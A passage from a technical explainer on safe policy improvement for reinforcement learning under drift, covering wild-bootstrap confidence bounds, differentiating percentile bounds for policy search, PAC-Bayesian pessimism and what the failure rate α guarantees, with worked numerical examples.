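The forecast needs a margin of error, which the Prognosticator paper doesn't provide. Drawing episodes at random, as before, would discard the drift, and each environment produced only one episode. Some estimates are also noisier than others. An episode whose behaviour policy resembled the new policy has a weight near 1, while another may have a small chance of a weight in the thousands.

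The wild bootstrap, which C. F. J. Wu proposed in 1986, leaves every episode in place and randomises only the errors around the fitted curve. SPIN applies it as follows:

1. Fit the curve and record the residuals eᵢ = Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ, where Ŷᵢ is the fitted value for episode i.
2. For each episode, toss a fair coin to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1.
3. Build an artificial series of performances, Yᵢ* = Ŷᵢ + σᵢeᵢ.
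4. Refit the curve to the artificial series and extrapolate it to get an artificial forecast ρ̂*.
5. Compute t* = (ρ̂* − ρ̂) / s*, where s* is the standard error of the artificial forecast.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, sort the values of t*, and let t*₁₋α be the value that a share 1 − α of them fall below.
7. The lower bound is ρ̂ − s × t*₁₋α, where s is the standard error of the original forecast.

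The standard error is s = √(Σ hᵢ²eᵢ²), where hᵢ is episode i's forecast weight and eᵢ is its residual. The formula for s* is the same but uses the residuals from the refitted curve. Each episode contributes its own residual, so the calculation uses no common noise level. A log of k episodes has 2ᵏ sign patterns, so one observed series yields up to 2ᵏ artificial ones. Chandak and colleagues say this seemingly unreasonable property led the statistician Enno Mammen to coin the name "wild bootstrap".

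The lower bound subtracts an upper quantile because, as with an average, the danger is that the estimate ρ̂ is too high. Let t = (ρ̂ − ρ) / s, where ρ is the true future performance, so that a large overshoot gives a large positive t. The bound is valid when ρ̂ − s × t*₁₋α ≤ ρ, which rearranges to t ≤ t*₁₋α. If the artificial t* has the same distribution as the real t, this holds with probability 1 − α.

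This method applies the studentised bootstrap of the previous section to a regression. The percentile version omits the standard errors and takes a low percentile of the artificial forecasts. SPIN uses the percentile version during the search for a candidate policy, where speed matters more, and the studentised version for the safety test.

### Five episodes worked through

The line through the five estimates has a slope of 0.064 per episode and passes through 0.64 at episode 3. At episode 6 it reaches 0.64 + 3 × 0.064 = 0.832.

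| Episode | Estimate | Fitted value | Residual | Forecast weight | Weight × residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.512 | −0.012 | −0.4 | 0.0048 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.576 | 0.044 | −0.1 | −0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.640 | −0.060 | 0.2 | −0.0120 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.704 | 0.036 | 0.5 | 0.0180 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.768 | −0.008 | 0.8 | −0.0064 |

Each artificial forecast is 0.832 plus the five numbers in the last column, after coin tosses decide which of them change sign. There are only 32 sign patterns, so we can check them all. The lowest forecast, 0.832 − 0.0456 = 0.7864, occurs when all five numbers are negative. The second lowest, 0.7952, occurs when only the number smallest in magnitude is positive. One pattern in 32 is 3.1% and two are 6.3%, so the 5th percentile is the second lowest forecast, and the percentile bound is about 0.795.

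For the studentised bound, the standard error s is 0.0235. The second largest t* over the 32 patterns is 1.68, which gives a bound of 0.832 − 0.0235 × 1.68 = 0.793. In the reverse order, the forecast is 0.448 and the percentile bound is 0.404. An operator with a baseline known to perform at 0.50 would therefore switch under the original order and keep the baseline under the reverse order.

These margins are too narrow to trust. The textbook t bound for a straight-line forecast, which assumes normal errors with equal variance, is 0.71. Most of the gap comes from fitting two coefficients to only five points, so the line partly fits the noise. Episode 5 strongly influences the fitted line, so its residual is only 0.008, yet it has the largest weight in the forecast. If the noise were equally large in every episode, s² would on average be about half the forecast's true variance. The same shrinkage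 occurs when the bootstrap refits the line. This raises t* a little, but at 1.68 it is still far below the 2.35 in the t table.

Reversing all the signs in a pattern turns t* into −t*, so the 32 values of t* are symmetric about zero. The same symmetry holds for logs of any length, even when the real errors are badly skewed. Chandak and colleagues note that random signs preserve the even moments of the residuals, such as the variance, and that the third moment of a random sign, which measures skewness, is zero. The ordinary studentised bootstrap can correct for skewness because its resamples are skewed in the same way as the data. Random signs remove that skewness from the artificial series, so the error in a one-sided bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k, as it does for the t bound. Lopsided random multipliers can be designed to preserve the third moment, but SPIN uses signs, following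 Davidson and Flachaire's work in econometrics.

### Why not resample in a more familiar way?

Chandak and colleagues considered three other bootstraps for regression. One of them, the pairs bootstrap, resamples episode numbers together with their estimates. This keeps the trend, since each estimate stays attached to its own time, but it treats the times as random, when the log actually contains exactly one episode 1, one episode 2 and so on. With five episodes, about 8% of resamples would contain neither of the last two, and their forecasts would have to extrapolate from the first three.

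The residual bootstrap keeps the times fixed but pools the residuals and reassigns them at random. This makes sense only if all episodes are equally noisy, since a huge residual from an episode with an extreme importance weight could be assigned to an episode whose behaviour policy was almost identical to the new policy. The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive episodes, which preserves correlations between neighbours, but it assumes that a run from early in the log could equally well have occurred late, which is false when there is drift.

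Random signs avoid these problems because each residual stays with its own episode. They also don't require normally distributed errors, whereas the t table would.

### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Chandak and colleagues prove that the wild bootstrap gives the right coverage in the limit. For the two-sided interval, as k → ∞,

Pr( ρ̂ − s × t*₁₋α/₂ ≤ ρ(π, k + δ) ≤ ρ̂ − s × t*α/₂ ) → 1 − α

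The same argument applies to a one-sided bound. The proof builds on a result by Djogbenou and colleagues about regression coefficients, which also applies to forecasts because a forecast is a weighted sum of coefficients.

The theorem assumes that the time features are correct. Chandak and colleagues prove it only for Fourier features, so it doesn't cover the straight line in the example. With the wrong features, the interval converges on the wrong forecast as the log grows, just as the average does under drift.

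It also requires every behaviour policy to give every action at least some fixed probability c in every state. This caps the importance weights and so bounds the errors, as Djogbenou and colleagues' result requires. But if c = 0.1 and an episode has 20 steps, the cap can be as high as 10²⁰. The limiting result still holds, but it might take an astronomical number of episodes to get close to it.

The episodes must also be independent. SPIN repeatedly collects episodes and, if the safety test allows, updates the policy used to collect the next ones. After the first update, the behaviour policy depends on earlier data, so the episodes are no longer independent. The Prognosticator paper acknowledges this problem for its own theorems, which Chandak and colleagues expect to hold without independence but have not proved. Strictly, SPIN's theorem covers only a log whose behaviour policies were set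 in advance.

The interval bounds the trend value f(k + δ)·b, which is the policy's average performance over all the environments that the future episode might have. The trend value leaves out the random term u for that particular episode. A hospital's 95% bound on a treatment's average result next Tuesday could therefore be valid even if the results that day turn out to be unusually bad.

### Sudden jumps and correlated noise

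Chandak and colleagues state that SPIN is unsuitable when performance jumps, for example when a robot is damaged or gets new sensors. Suppose performance is 0.4 for three episodes and 0.7 from then on. A straight line fitted to the first five episodes slopes upward and forecasts 0.79 for the sixth, above the true value of 0.7. A jump after the log ends is worse, because no analysis of the log can detect it.

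When the operator knows when the jumps happen, old data can still help. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, divide time into intervals at known change points and assume that rewards stay fixed within each interval. They mainly study one-step problems such as recommending a film, where there is plenty of old data but only a little from the current interval. They use the old data to train a model r̂ that predicts rewards, and then estimate the new policy's current performance as

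average of Σₐ π(a | s) r̂(s, a) + average of (π(a | s) / β(a | s)) × (r − r̂(s, a))

In the basic version, the estimate is the sum of two averages, both computed only from data in the current interval. The first is the model's prediction of what the policy will earn, and the second is a weighted average of the model's errors on current rewards. If a model fitted to old data predicts 0.70 and its weighted errors average −0.05, the estimate is 0.65. An outdated model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The full method also rescales and shifts the old predictions to fit the current data. This adds a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the amount of current data, and the confidence interval's coverage approaches the intended level as n grows.

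Liu and colleagues tested their method on film ratings from the MovieLens website, split into 24 periods of 60 days with about 2,000 active users. Pooling the current period with just one earlier period biased the ordinary estimators so much that their 95% confidence intervals fell short of 95% coverage. The new method reached that coverage with narrower intervals than the other methods that did. It also gave valid one-sided intervals in a simulated ten-step problem with only ten episodes per period. But all of these confidence intervals are for performance in the current period. For the next period, Liu and colleagues fit a curve to the series of estimates, as Prognosticator does, and report the forecast's error without a bound.

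Correlated noise is a less obvious problem. An outbreak of flu could depress a treatment's results for several days in a row, so that the errors of neighbouring episodes tend to have the same sign. The wild bootstrap's independent coin tosses break up these runs, so its artificial forecasts vary too little. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further episode, then for a long log and a flat trend the true variance of the forecast is three times the wild bootstrap's estimate. A bound with a nominal error rate of 5% would then be too high about 17% of the time. Chandak and colleagues suggest time-series models that allow for such correlations, and versions of the wild bootstrap designed for them, but leave this to future work.

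### When the policy causes the drift

SPIN also assumes that the drift would have been the same whatever the system did. Chandak (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems*, distinguishes this passive drift from active drift, which results from the system's past actions, and hybrid drift, which is a mixture of the two. Drift is active when, for example, recommendations change what users like or hard use wears out a motor.

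*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates active drift with a robot that does one task a day. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but each run wears the motors and slightly reduces all later rewards. If the reduction is 1% per run, then after 23 days of running the robot earns less per run than it would have earned by walking with undamaged motors. A method that assumes passive drift models the decline as the result of outside causes. It keeps selecting running because running still earns more than walking on any given day.

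If the robot mostly ran while the operator was recording, the estimated performance of walking also falls over time. Extrapolating that fall would underestimate how well walking would perform in the future, because the motors would wear less if the robot walked.

The OPEN method replaces the fixed trend over time with a fixed rule of change. It assumes that a policy's performance in the next episode depends only on its performance in the current one and on which policy the system actually runs, and that this dependence doesn't change over time. To learn this rule for a new policy, OPEN uses importance weights twice. The estimate Yᵢ₊₁ already corrects for the actions in episode i + 1. Multiplying it by the weight for all of episode i also corrects for how the old policy's actions changed the environment. On average, the product equals the performance the new policy would have had in episode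 i + 1 if it had also run in episode i.

The extra weight adds a lot of noise. In the earlier 20-step coin example, where the new policy picks the first class with probability 0.9, using the product of two weights instead of one raises the variance from about 20,000 to about 390 million. OPEN reduces this noise by normalising the weights, as weighted importance sampling does.

A second difficulty is that OPEN predicts each performance from the previous one, of which it has only a noisy estimate. Noise in a regression's input biases the coefficient towards zero, however long the log is. If the noise and the performances have equal mean squares, the coefficient comes out at half its true value. OPEN therefore first predicts each estimate from the one before it, then uses this smoother prediction as the input. This method, called instrumental-variable regression, works because the noise in one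 episode's estimate is uncorrelated with the previous estimate.

In simulations with active or hybrid drift, OPEN generally forecast better than the version of Prognosticator that weights episodes. It also did better in a diabetes simulation with purely passive drift, the case Prognosticator was designed for. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to Prognosticator's Fourier features, which extrapolate less well and make the results sensitive to the number of features. SPIN's forecasts use the same kind of features, so the criticism applies to them too. OPEN's errors were still sometimes large when the environment changed quickly. Its theorems show that the fitted coefficients converge to the true ones when the rule of change is linear, but they do not give a confidence bound on the forecast.

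## How is a policy that maximises the bound found?

Every bound so far applies to one policy at a time. To find a candidate policy, an algorithm must score and rank a huge number of policies on the same log. An optimiser can push the most obvious score, the importance-weighted estimate, to impossible values.

In the advertising example, suppose a fair coin chooses between the two classes at each of 20 steps, and the log holds 10,000 episodes, one of which contains a single click. The features usually differ from step to step, so a flexible policy can match the coin's choice in all 20 of that episode's states. The episode then has a weight of 2²⁰ and alone adds about 105 clicks to the estimate (2²⁰ / 10,000), although no policy can earn more than 20. The 5th percentile of the resampled means barely changes, because about 37% of the resamples leave that episode out.

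Chandak and colleagues maximise the lower bound because the candidate policy still has to pass the safety test, and a policy with a high estimate may fail if its margin of error is wide. The test limits the risk however the candidate is found, so a poor search mostly means missing improvements.

Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, explain the theoretical appeal of this approach, which the field calls pessimism. Suppose that the estimate ρ̂(π) is within a margin c(π) of the true performance for every policy at once. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one with the highest value of ρ̂ − c. Then

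ρ(π̂) ≥ ρ̂(π̂) − c(π̂) ≥ ρ̂(π*) − c(π*) ≥ ρ(π*) − 2c(π*)

The loss depends only on how well the log covers the best policy. If the search maximised ρ̂ alone, the same steps would give ρ(π*) − c(π*) − c(π̂), and c(π̂) can be very large, as in the example with the single click. The argument is valid only if the margins hold for all policies simultaneously. A bootstrap bound holds only for a policy fixed in advance, so the argument motivates maximising a bootstrap bound but does not guarantee the result.

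### The 2015 search

Thomas and colleagues put a fifth of the episodes in a training set for the search and keep the rest for the safety test. The search gives each policy the score

score(π) = g(π) if L_m(π) ≥ ρ₀, and L_m(π) otherwise

Here g(π) is the weighted importance sampling estimate, ρ₀ is the baseline's performance, and L_m(π) is a prediction of the lower bound that the test will compute from its m episodes. The search maximises the predicted bound until it finds policies whose predicted bound reaches the baseline, then maximises the estimate among those policies.

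The prediction matters because the two sets differ in size. Ten training episodes go with 40 test episodes, and a bound from 40 episodes is much tighter. For the t bound, the algorithm takes the mean and standard deviation from the training set but divides by √m and uses m − 1 degrees of freedom. For BCa, it draws m returns per resample instead of n. (The acceleration term still comes from the n training episodes, so with a long upper tail and m larger than n the prediction comes out slightly too high.)

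In the ten-episode example, the t bound for the coin rises from 0.19 to 0.36 when the algorithm predicts it for 40 episodes. The policy with the highest bound also changes, from θ = 0.53 to θ = 0.66, where θ is the probability of picking A. The search may propose a bolder policy when there is more test data to confirm it.

With the two-part score, the search tends to go further and end at the edge of the acceptable set, where a candidate fails if the test set is even slightly less favourable than the training set. If the baseline were 0.36, for example, every θ from just above 0.50 to about 0.85 would have a high enough predicted bound, and the best estimate among them is at 0.85. The predictions also shrink the margin to suit m episodes but make no allowance for the test set having a different average from the training set. Thomas and colleagues report that when training episodes are few,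 the search finds a policy that is predicted to pass easily but fails.

The score is hard to optimise because it jumps when a policy's predicted bound crosses the baseline. The BCa bound also has small jumps, because its bias term z₀ depends on a count of resampled means. Thomas and colleagues use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs no derivatives. It draws a batch of parameter vectors from a normal distribution, scores them, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones and reshapes its spread to match the directions that improved the score. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so the jumps do little harm. Each BCa score takes 2,000 resamples, and Thomas and colleagues list the heavy computation as a main drawback of their method.

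### Staying close to the initial policy

To limit overfitting, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures with the initial policy π₀:

μ(a | s) = q π(a | s) + (1 − q) π₀(a | s)

The optimiser can choose any π, but the mixing weight q limits how far the mixture can move from π₀. If π₀ gives an action a probability of 0.4 and q = 0.5, the mixture must give that action a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

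Mixing also limits the importance weights when π₀ produced the log. In the 20-step coin example, mixing "always show the first class" with the coin at q = 0.2 gives that class a probability of 0.6. No per-step ratio then exceeds 1.2, and the largest possible weight falls from 2²⁰ to 1.2²⁰, or about 38.

The algorithm chooses q by cross-validation:

1. Split the training set into k parts, where k is 20 or half the number of training episodes, whichever is smaller.
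2. For a given q, leave out one part and search for the best mixture on the others.
3. Score that mixture on the part left out, still predicting the bound for m test episodes.
4. Repeat for every part and average the scores.
5. Take the q with the highest average, and run a final search with it on the whole training set.

If the algorithm tried 11 values of q with 20 parts, it would need 221 searches. The scores are also crude when data are scarce. With 40 or fewer training episodes, each part contains only about two, and a bound computed from two weighted returns is mostly noise. Averaging over the parts helps, but the searches for different parts share most of their data.

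Even so, the restriction seems to help. With the concentration-inequality bound, Thomas and colleagues could improve on the initial mountain-car policy using 900 episodes without cross-validation, but only 400 when they used it. Their incremental algorithm, which alternates between collecting data and searching, uses cross-validation only until the policy first changes. Using it after that made the runs much slower and brought little further improvement.

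### Differentiating the bound, link by link

SPIN uses gradient ascent instead. The gradient ∇L lists the rate at which the bound L changes with each of the policy's parameters, and gradient ascent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction of ∇L. SPIN computes the gradient by differentiating each stage of the calculation that leads from the parameters to the bound.

The first link connects the parameters θ to the action probabilities. A common choice is the softmax policy, which gives each action a score that depends on the state. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. They change smoothly with the parameters, and ∇ ln π(a | s) has a simple formula.

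Next come the importance weights. The logged actions and the behaviour policy's probabilities are fixed numbers, so only the numerators depend on θ. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the weight for steps 1 to t has the gradient

∇wₜ = wₜ × Σⱼ≤ₜ ∇ ln π(aⱼ | sⱼ)

The per-decision estimate for episode i is Yᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ wₜ. Putting the gradients of the weights into this sum and collecting the terms for each action gives

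∇Yᵢ = Σⱼ ∇ ln π(aⱼ | sⱼ) × ( Σₜ≥ⱼ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ wₜ )

Each action's term is multiplied by the sum of the weighted rewards from its step onwards. Suppose an episode has two steps, a reward of 1 at each, γ = 1, and ratios of 1.2 and 0.8. The weights are 1.2 and 0.96, so the first action's term is multiplied by 2.16 and the second's by 0.96. Making the first action more likely raises the weights on both rewards, while making the second more likely raises only the second weight.

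The forecast weights hᵢ do not depend on the policy, so the gradient of the forecast is

∇ρ̂ = Σᵢ hᵢ ∇Yᵢ

Chandak and colleagues derived this for Prognosticator, which maximises the forecast itself. When the forecast is a plain average, every weight hᵢ is 1/n. When it comes from a straight line fitted to five episodes, the first two weights are negative, so the search moves towards policies that would have done worse in those two episodes. With Fourier features, the weights alternate in sign along the log, which favours policies whose performance rose from one episode to the next.

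### One replicate carries the gradient

With the random signs σᵢ held fixed, a wild-bootstrap forecast is the original forecast plus the signed errors:

ρ̂* = ρ̂ + Σᵢ σᵢ hᵢ eᵢ

The residuals eᵢ are weighted sums of the estimates Yᵢ. Each artificial forecast is therefore also a weighted sum of the Yᵢ, with weights that do not depend on the policy, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of the ∇Yᵢ. In the stationary case, a resampled mean and its gradient weight each episode by the number of times it was drawn.

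Sorting looks like the difficult link, but it only rearranges the list. Suppose three artificial forecasts are 0.81, 0.79 and 0.83, and the bound is the smallest. Sorting gives 0.79, 0.81, 0.83. In matrix form the sorted list is Γ times the original list, where Γ has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. A tiny change to the policy moves the three numbers slightly but leaves their order, and hence Γ, unchanged. The derivative of Γ is therefore zero, and the chain rule leaves

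∂L/∂(original list) = Γᵀ × ∂L/∂(sorted list)

The transpose of a permutation matrix is its inverse, so this step puts the derivatives back in the original order. The derivative with respect to the sorted list is (1, 0, 0), and un-sorting turns it into (0, 1, 0), so only the second forecast has a nonzero derivative.

The gradient of a percentile bound is the gradient of the one replicate in the chosen position, so the algorithm needs only one weighted sum of the episodes' gradients, however many replicates there are. Chandak and colleagues call their method a straight-through estimator, a name usually given to approximations, but this derivative is exact when there are no ties.

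In the five-episode example of the previous section, the percentile bound was 0.795, the second lowest of 32 artificial forecasts. The weights of that replicate differ a good deal from those of the forecast:

| Episode | Estimate | Weight in the forecast | Weight in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.4 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.1 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.5 | −0.22 |
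| 5 | 0.76 | 0.8 | 1.36 |

The coefficient on episode 4's estimate has changed sign. That estimate lies above the fitted line, so raising it raises the forecast but also enlarges the error, which this replicate subtracts. Episode 5 has the most influence on the gradient, so a search that follows it mostly looks for a policy that does better in the latest episode.

Negative weights can also mislead the search. A policy that never takes the actions logged in episode 1 has an estimate of zero for that episode, even if its own actions would have done well. If Y₁ fell from 0.50 to 0 and the other estimates stayed the same, the trend would look steeper and the forecast would rise from 0.832 to 1.032. The errors would also grow, but the percentile bound would still rise from 0.795 to 0.826. The weighted regression described earlier would largely avoid this, but SPIN does not use it.

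### The extra terms of the studentised bound

The studentised bound is L = ρ̂ − s t*, where t* = (ρ̂* − ρ̂) / s* comes from the replicate in the chosen position. Sorting again selects one replicate, but three other quantities now depend on the policy as well: the forecast ρ̂, its standard error s, and the replicate's standard error s*. The product and quotient rules give

∇L = ∇ρ̂ − t* ∇s − (s / s*) × (∇ρ̂* − ∇ρ̂ − t* ∇s*)

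Since s² = Σ hᵢ² eᵢ², the gradient of the standard error is

∇s = (1/s) × Σᵢ hᵢ² eᵢ ∇eᵢ

The formula for ∇s* is the same but uses the residuals from the refitted curve. The second term of ∇L steers the search away from policies with noisy forecasts, and the last term accounts for changes in t*. Dividing by s* can make the gradient unstable when the log is short, because the refitted curve may then pass very close to all the artificial points. Sorting the t* values also requires a standard error for every replicate at every gradient step. The percentile bound does not need these standard errors.

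### The bound as a function of θ

An exact gradient still doesn't guarantee that the search finds the highest bound, as the ten-episode example shows. In the log, A succeeded three times and B twice. If a resample contains a successes of A and b successes of B, its mean is 0.2(θa + (1 − θ)b), a straight line in θ. The chance of each pair (a, b) follows from drawing ten times with probability 0.3 for a success of A, 0.2 for a success of B and 0.5 for neither. Sorting the outcomes for each θ and taking the first value at which the total chance reaches 5% gives the exact percentile bound:

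| θ | Pair (a, b) at the 5th percentile | Bound | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | (4, 0) | 0.8θ | 0.8 |
| 0.2 to 0.25 | (0, 1) | 0.2(1 − θ) | −0.2 |
| 0.25 to 0.4 | (3, 0) | 0.6θ | 0.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | (0, 2) | 0.4(1 − θ) | −0.4 |
| 0.5 to 2/3 | (2, 0) | 0.4θ | 0.4 |
| 2/3 to 0.75 | (0, 4) | 0.8(1 − θ) | −0.8 |
| 0.75 to 1 | (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0 |

At θ = 0.6, for instance, the outcomes below 0.24 have a total chance of 3.9%. Including those equal to 0.24 raises it to 6.2%, so the bound is 0.24.

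The bound is highest at θ = 2/3, where it is about 0.267. The estimate keeps rising until θ = 1, so maximising the bound gives a more moderate policy than maximising the estimate. The bound also has two lower peaks, 0.16 at θ = 0.2 and 0.24 at θ = 0.4, and it is flat from θ = 0.75 onwards. Gradient ascent with very small steps goes to θ = 0.2 from any start below 0.25, to 0.4 from a start between 0.25 and 0.5, and to 2/3 from a start between 0.5 and 0.75. From a start above 0.75, it doesn't move. With a random starting point, it would find the best policy one time in four.

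The worst place to start the search here is the policy that produced the log, although it is the most natural choice. That policy, the coin with θ = 0.5, is at the bottom of a dip between two peaks. Resamples with two successes of A, two of B or one of each all have the value 0.2 there, but their slopes are 0.4, −0.4 and 0. The gradient therefore depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties. If it breaks them at random and picks one of these three kinds, the search moves towards the higher peak 36% of the time, moves towards the lower one 16% of the time and stays put 48% of the time. Chandak and colleagues assume that no two values are equal, but a log of short episodes with yes-or-no rewards can easily violate this assumption.

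Larger steps can jump over a dip, but then they don't settle on a peak. Starting from θ = 0.51 with a learning rate of 0.1 (each step is a tenth of the slope), plain ascent reaches 0.67, falls back to 0.59 and then cycles between 0.59, 0.63 and 0.67.

This curve is already exact, so more resamples wouldn't remove the kinks. More episodes would shrink them, because the distribution of the resampled mean would approach a smooth bell shape. Running the search from several starting points is a precaution that takes little computation. None of these policies has a bound close to 0.5, though, so with so little data even a perfect search would leave the coin in place.

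### SPIN's settings

Chandak and colleagues accept the less accurate percentile bound in SPIN's search because an error there can at worst produce a bad candidate. They use 200 resamples per evaluation in the search and 500 in the safety test.

With α = 5%, the method allows each of the two bounds in the test a failure rate of 2.5%, and the search uses the same level. The gradient therefore comes from the fifth lowest of 200 artificial forecasts. (Read literally, the printed algorithms halve α twice, which would make it the second or third lowest.) The position of that forecast is also noisy, because the fifth lowest of 200 random forecasts typically corresponds to a true percentile anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.6. As written, the algorithm also draws new signs each time it evaluates the bound, so the gradient changes between steps even if the policy hardly does. This randomness can occasionally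 move the search off a flat stretch.

In the experiments, each policy ran for δ = 2, 4, 6 or 8 episodes before the next update. Each search used a learning rate of 0.1 and took between 2δ and 5δ gradient steps, which is between 4 and 40 steps. Such short searches stay fairly close to their starting point, which may limit overfitting much as mixing with the initial policy does, although Chandak and colleagues do not present this as a safeguard.

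They also add an entropy bonus to the search objective. Entropy measures how random a policy is. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus discourages nearly deterministic policies, because a candidate that passes the safety test becomes the behaviour policy for the next round. A nearly deterministic behaviour policy produces a log with extreme importance weights for almost any other policy, and it stops visiting parts of the environment that may have improved since. The safety test does not include the bonus, so the bonus cannot make a bad policy look safe.

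In the ten-episode example, the bonus would give the flat stretch a slight slope back towards the peak at 2/3. With a bonus weight of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, getting from θ = 0.9 to 0.75 would take about 100 steps, more than any of SPIN's searches had. A larger weight would speed this up but would also pull the search towards random behaviour. In the Prognosticator experiments, Chandak and colleagues found the results particularly sensitive to this weight and had to search for a good value. The policy adapted slowly when the weight was too high, and overfitted the forecast and became almost deterministic when it was too low. SPIN's experiments covered weights from 0.00005 to 1.

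### Bounds that need no resampling

The simplest way to penalise uncertainty without resampling is to subtract a multiple of the standard error from the estimate, which has the same form as the t bound. Aouali and colleagues trace the use of such variance penalties in learning from logs to Swaminathan and Joachims in 2015.

In one-step problems, subtracting this penalty makes the t bound a concave function of the policy's action probabilities, so it can't have a second, lower peak, as the percentile bound can. The t bound is concave because each weighted return is linear in those probabilities and the standard error of such returns is convex. For the ten episodes, it peaks at 0.196 when θ = 0.53 and falls smoothly on both sides, so gradient ascent with small steps finds the peak from any starting point. With longer episodes, the weights are products of several probabilities, and the t bound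 need not be concave. It is also a poor approximation when the weights are skewed, but that is acceptable during the search if the test that follows uses a better bound.

PAC-Bayesian objectives are more ambitious. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) They consider a policy whose parameters come from a probability distribution, and they penalise the distance between that distribution and a prior fixed before looking at the data, usually one centred on the policy that produced the log. Aouali and colleagues derive such a bound for one-step problems with rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − α, the estimate differs from the true performance by at most

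√( (K + ln(4√n/α)) / 2n ) + (K + ln(4/α)) / (nc) + B + cV/2

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. V is roughly the average squared importance weight. B is the bias from clipping or otherwise shrinking the weights, and is zero if the algorithm doesn't change them. The constant c must be fixed in advance, and 1/√n is a reasonable choice when the weights have an upper limit.

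All these terms can be computed from the log and differentiated. Differentiating the average over random parameters requires reparameterisation. The algorithm writes each parameter as a mean plus a spread times standard normal noise, draws the noise first, and then differentiates with respect to the mean and the spread. The gradients can be very noisy when there are many actions.

The inequality holds for all distributions over policies at once, so a search can maximise the bound without invalidating it. The argument for pessimism depends on this property, which bootstrap bounds lack. But the margin is much wider. In the most favourable case, where K is zero and every weight is 1, 10,000 one-step episodes, half of them successes, give a margin of about 0.072 at α = 5%. The t bound's margin for a single fixed policy is 0.008. With ten episodes, the PAC-Bayesian margin is above 2 on a scale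 from 0 to 1, so the bound is useless as a guarantee, though its gradient can still guide a search.

Aouali and colleagues tested the objective on logs they made from two image-classification datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST. The image is the state, the chosen label is the action, and the reward depends on whether the label is right. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the images and used the rest for the log. When every method used the same clipped importance weights, maximising their bound gave better policies than maximising three earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds, except when the logging policy chose labels almost at random. All the methods improved on the logging policy. These are one-step problems with ten actions and tens of thousands of episodes. They measured how good the learned policies were, but not how often a method would deploy one worse than the baseline.

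They also propose an objective that takes less computation, keeping the main terms but dropping the guarantee. It penalises the squared distance between the policy's parameters and the logging policy's, plus the variance and bias terms, each with a weight that the user must tune. It performed the same as an older objective by London and Sandler, which penalises only the squared distance. Staying close to the logging policy, which the 2015 search achieves by mixing, may therefore explain much of these methods' performance.

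Another approach builds the pessimism into the weights. Gabbianelli and colleagues add a constant to the denominator, which gives π(a | s) / (β(a | s) + constant), and prove a bound whose margin is the same for every policy, so maximising the bound is the same as maximising the estimate. The constant discourages actions that the old policy rarely took. In the ten-episode example, the coin gave both actions the same probability, so the constant shrinks every estimate by the same factor and the search still selects "always A".

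These methods do not extend easily to long episodes. In a one-step problem, computing V and B requires only a sum over the actions available in each logged state. With several steps, the sums would include states that are not in the log, and the squared weights would again grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

How easy an objective is to optimise may matter as much as its statistical accuracy. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, argues that when there are very many actions, the main obstacle to learning from logs is difficult optimisation rather than inaccurate estimates. He recommends objectives based on the logarithm of the policy's probabilities, which are easier to optimise, and reports that they consistently did better than sophisticated estimators on datasets with up to a million actions.

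A simple objective of this kind multiplies the log-probability of each logged action by its reward and adds up the results. For the ten episodes this is 3 ln θ + 2 ln(1 − θ), which has a single peak at θ = 0.6. The objective contains no margin of error, and its peak would stay at 0.6 if the log were a hundred times longer with the same proportions, whereas the bound-maximising policy would move towards "always A" as the evidence for A grew.

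## What does the confidence level promise about deploying a worse policy?

The safety test decides whether to deploy a candidate policy, however the search found it, and the allowed failure rate α sets how strict the test is. If many operators with the same problem each collected a log and ran the same algorithm, on average at most a fraction α of them should end up with a policy worse than the baseline.

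The requirement does not limit how much worse the policy can be. An algorithm that ignored the log, kept the baseline 95% of the time and otherwise deployed the worst possible policy would meet it exactly. A real test does better, because a very bad policy passes only if the test overestimates its performance by a large amount. If estimates are normally distributed, a policy just below the baseline passes a 5% test in 5% of logs, while one a standard error below passes in only 0.4%. But this extra protection depends on the shape of the distribution, and importance-weighted returns are often far from normally distributed.

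α is also not the probability that a particular deployed policy is bad. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts the search proposes a better policy only 100 times, and that the other 900 candidates are slightly worse than the baseline. If the test passes 30% of the better policies and 5% of the worse ones, the operators deploy 30 good policies and 45 bad ones. The failure rate is 4.5%, which is within the limit, yet 60% of the deployed policies are worse than the baseline. If the search had instead proposed a better policy 900 times, fewer than 2% of the deployed policies would be worse. Thomas and colleagues describe "this policy is safe" as a statement about our belief given the data. That belief should also depend on how good the search's candidates usually are, which α does not measure.

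Finally, performance is an average. A treatment policy can beat the baseline by helping most patients slightly while harming a few of them badly.

### The price of a smaller α

Reducing α widens the margin between the estimate and the bound, so more good policies fail the test. The table assumes normal errors, a baseline whose performance is known, a candidate that is truly better by 0.05, and weighted returns with a standard deviation of 0.5.

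| α | Margin, in standard errors | Chance of passing with 620 test episodes | Episodes needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 89% | 450 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 80% | 620 |
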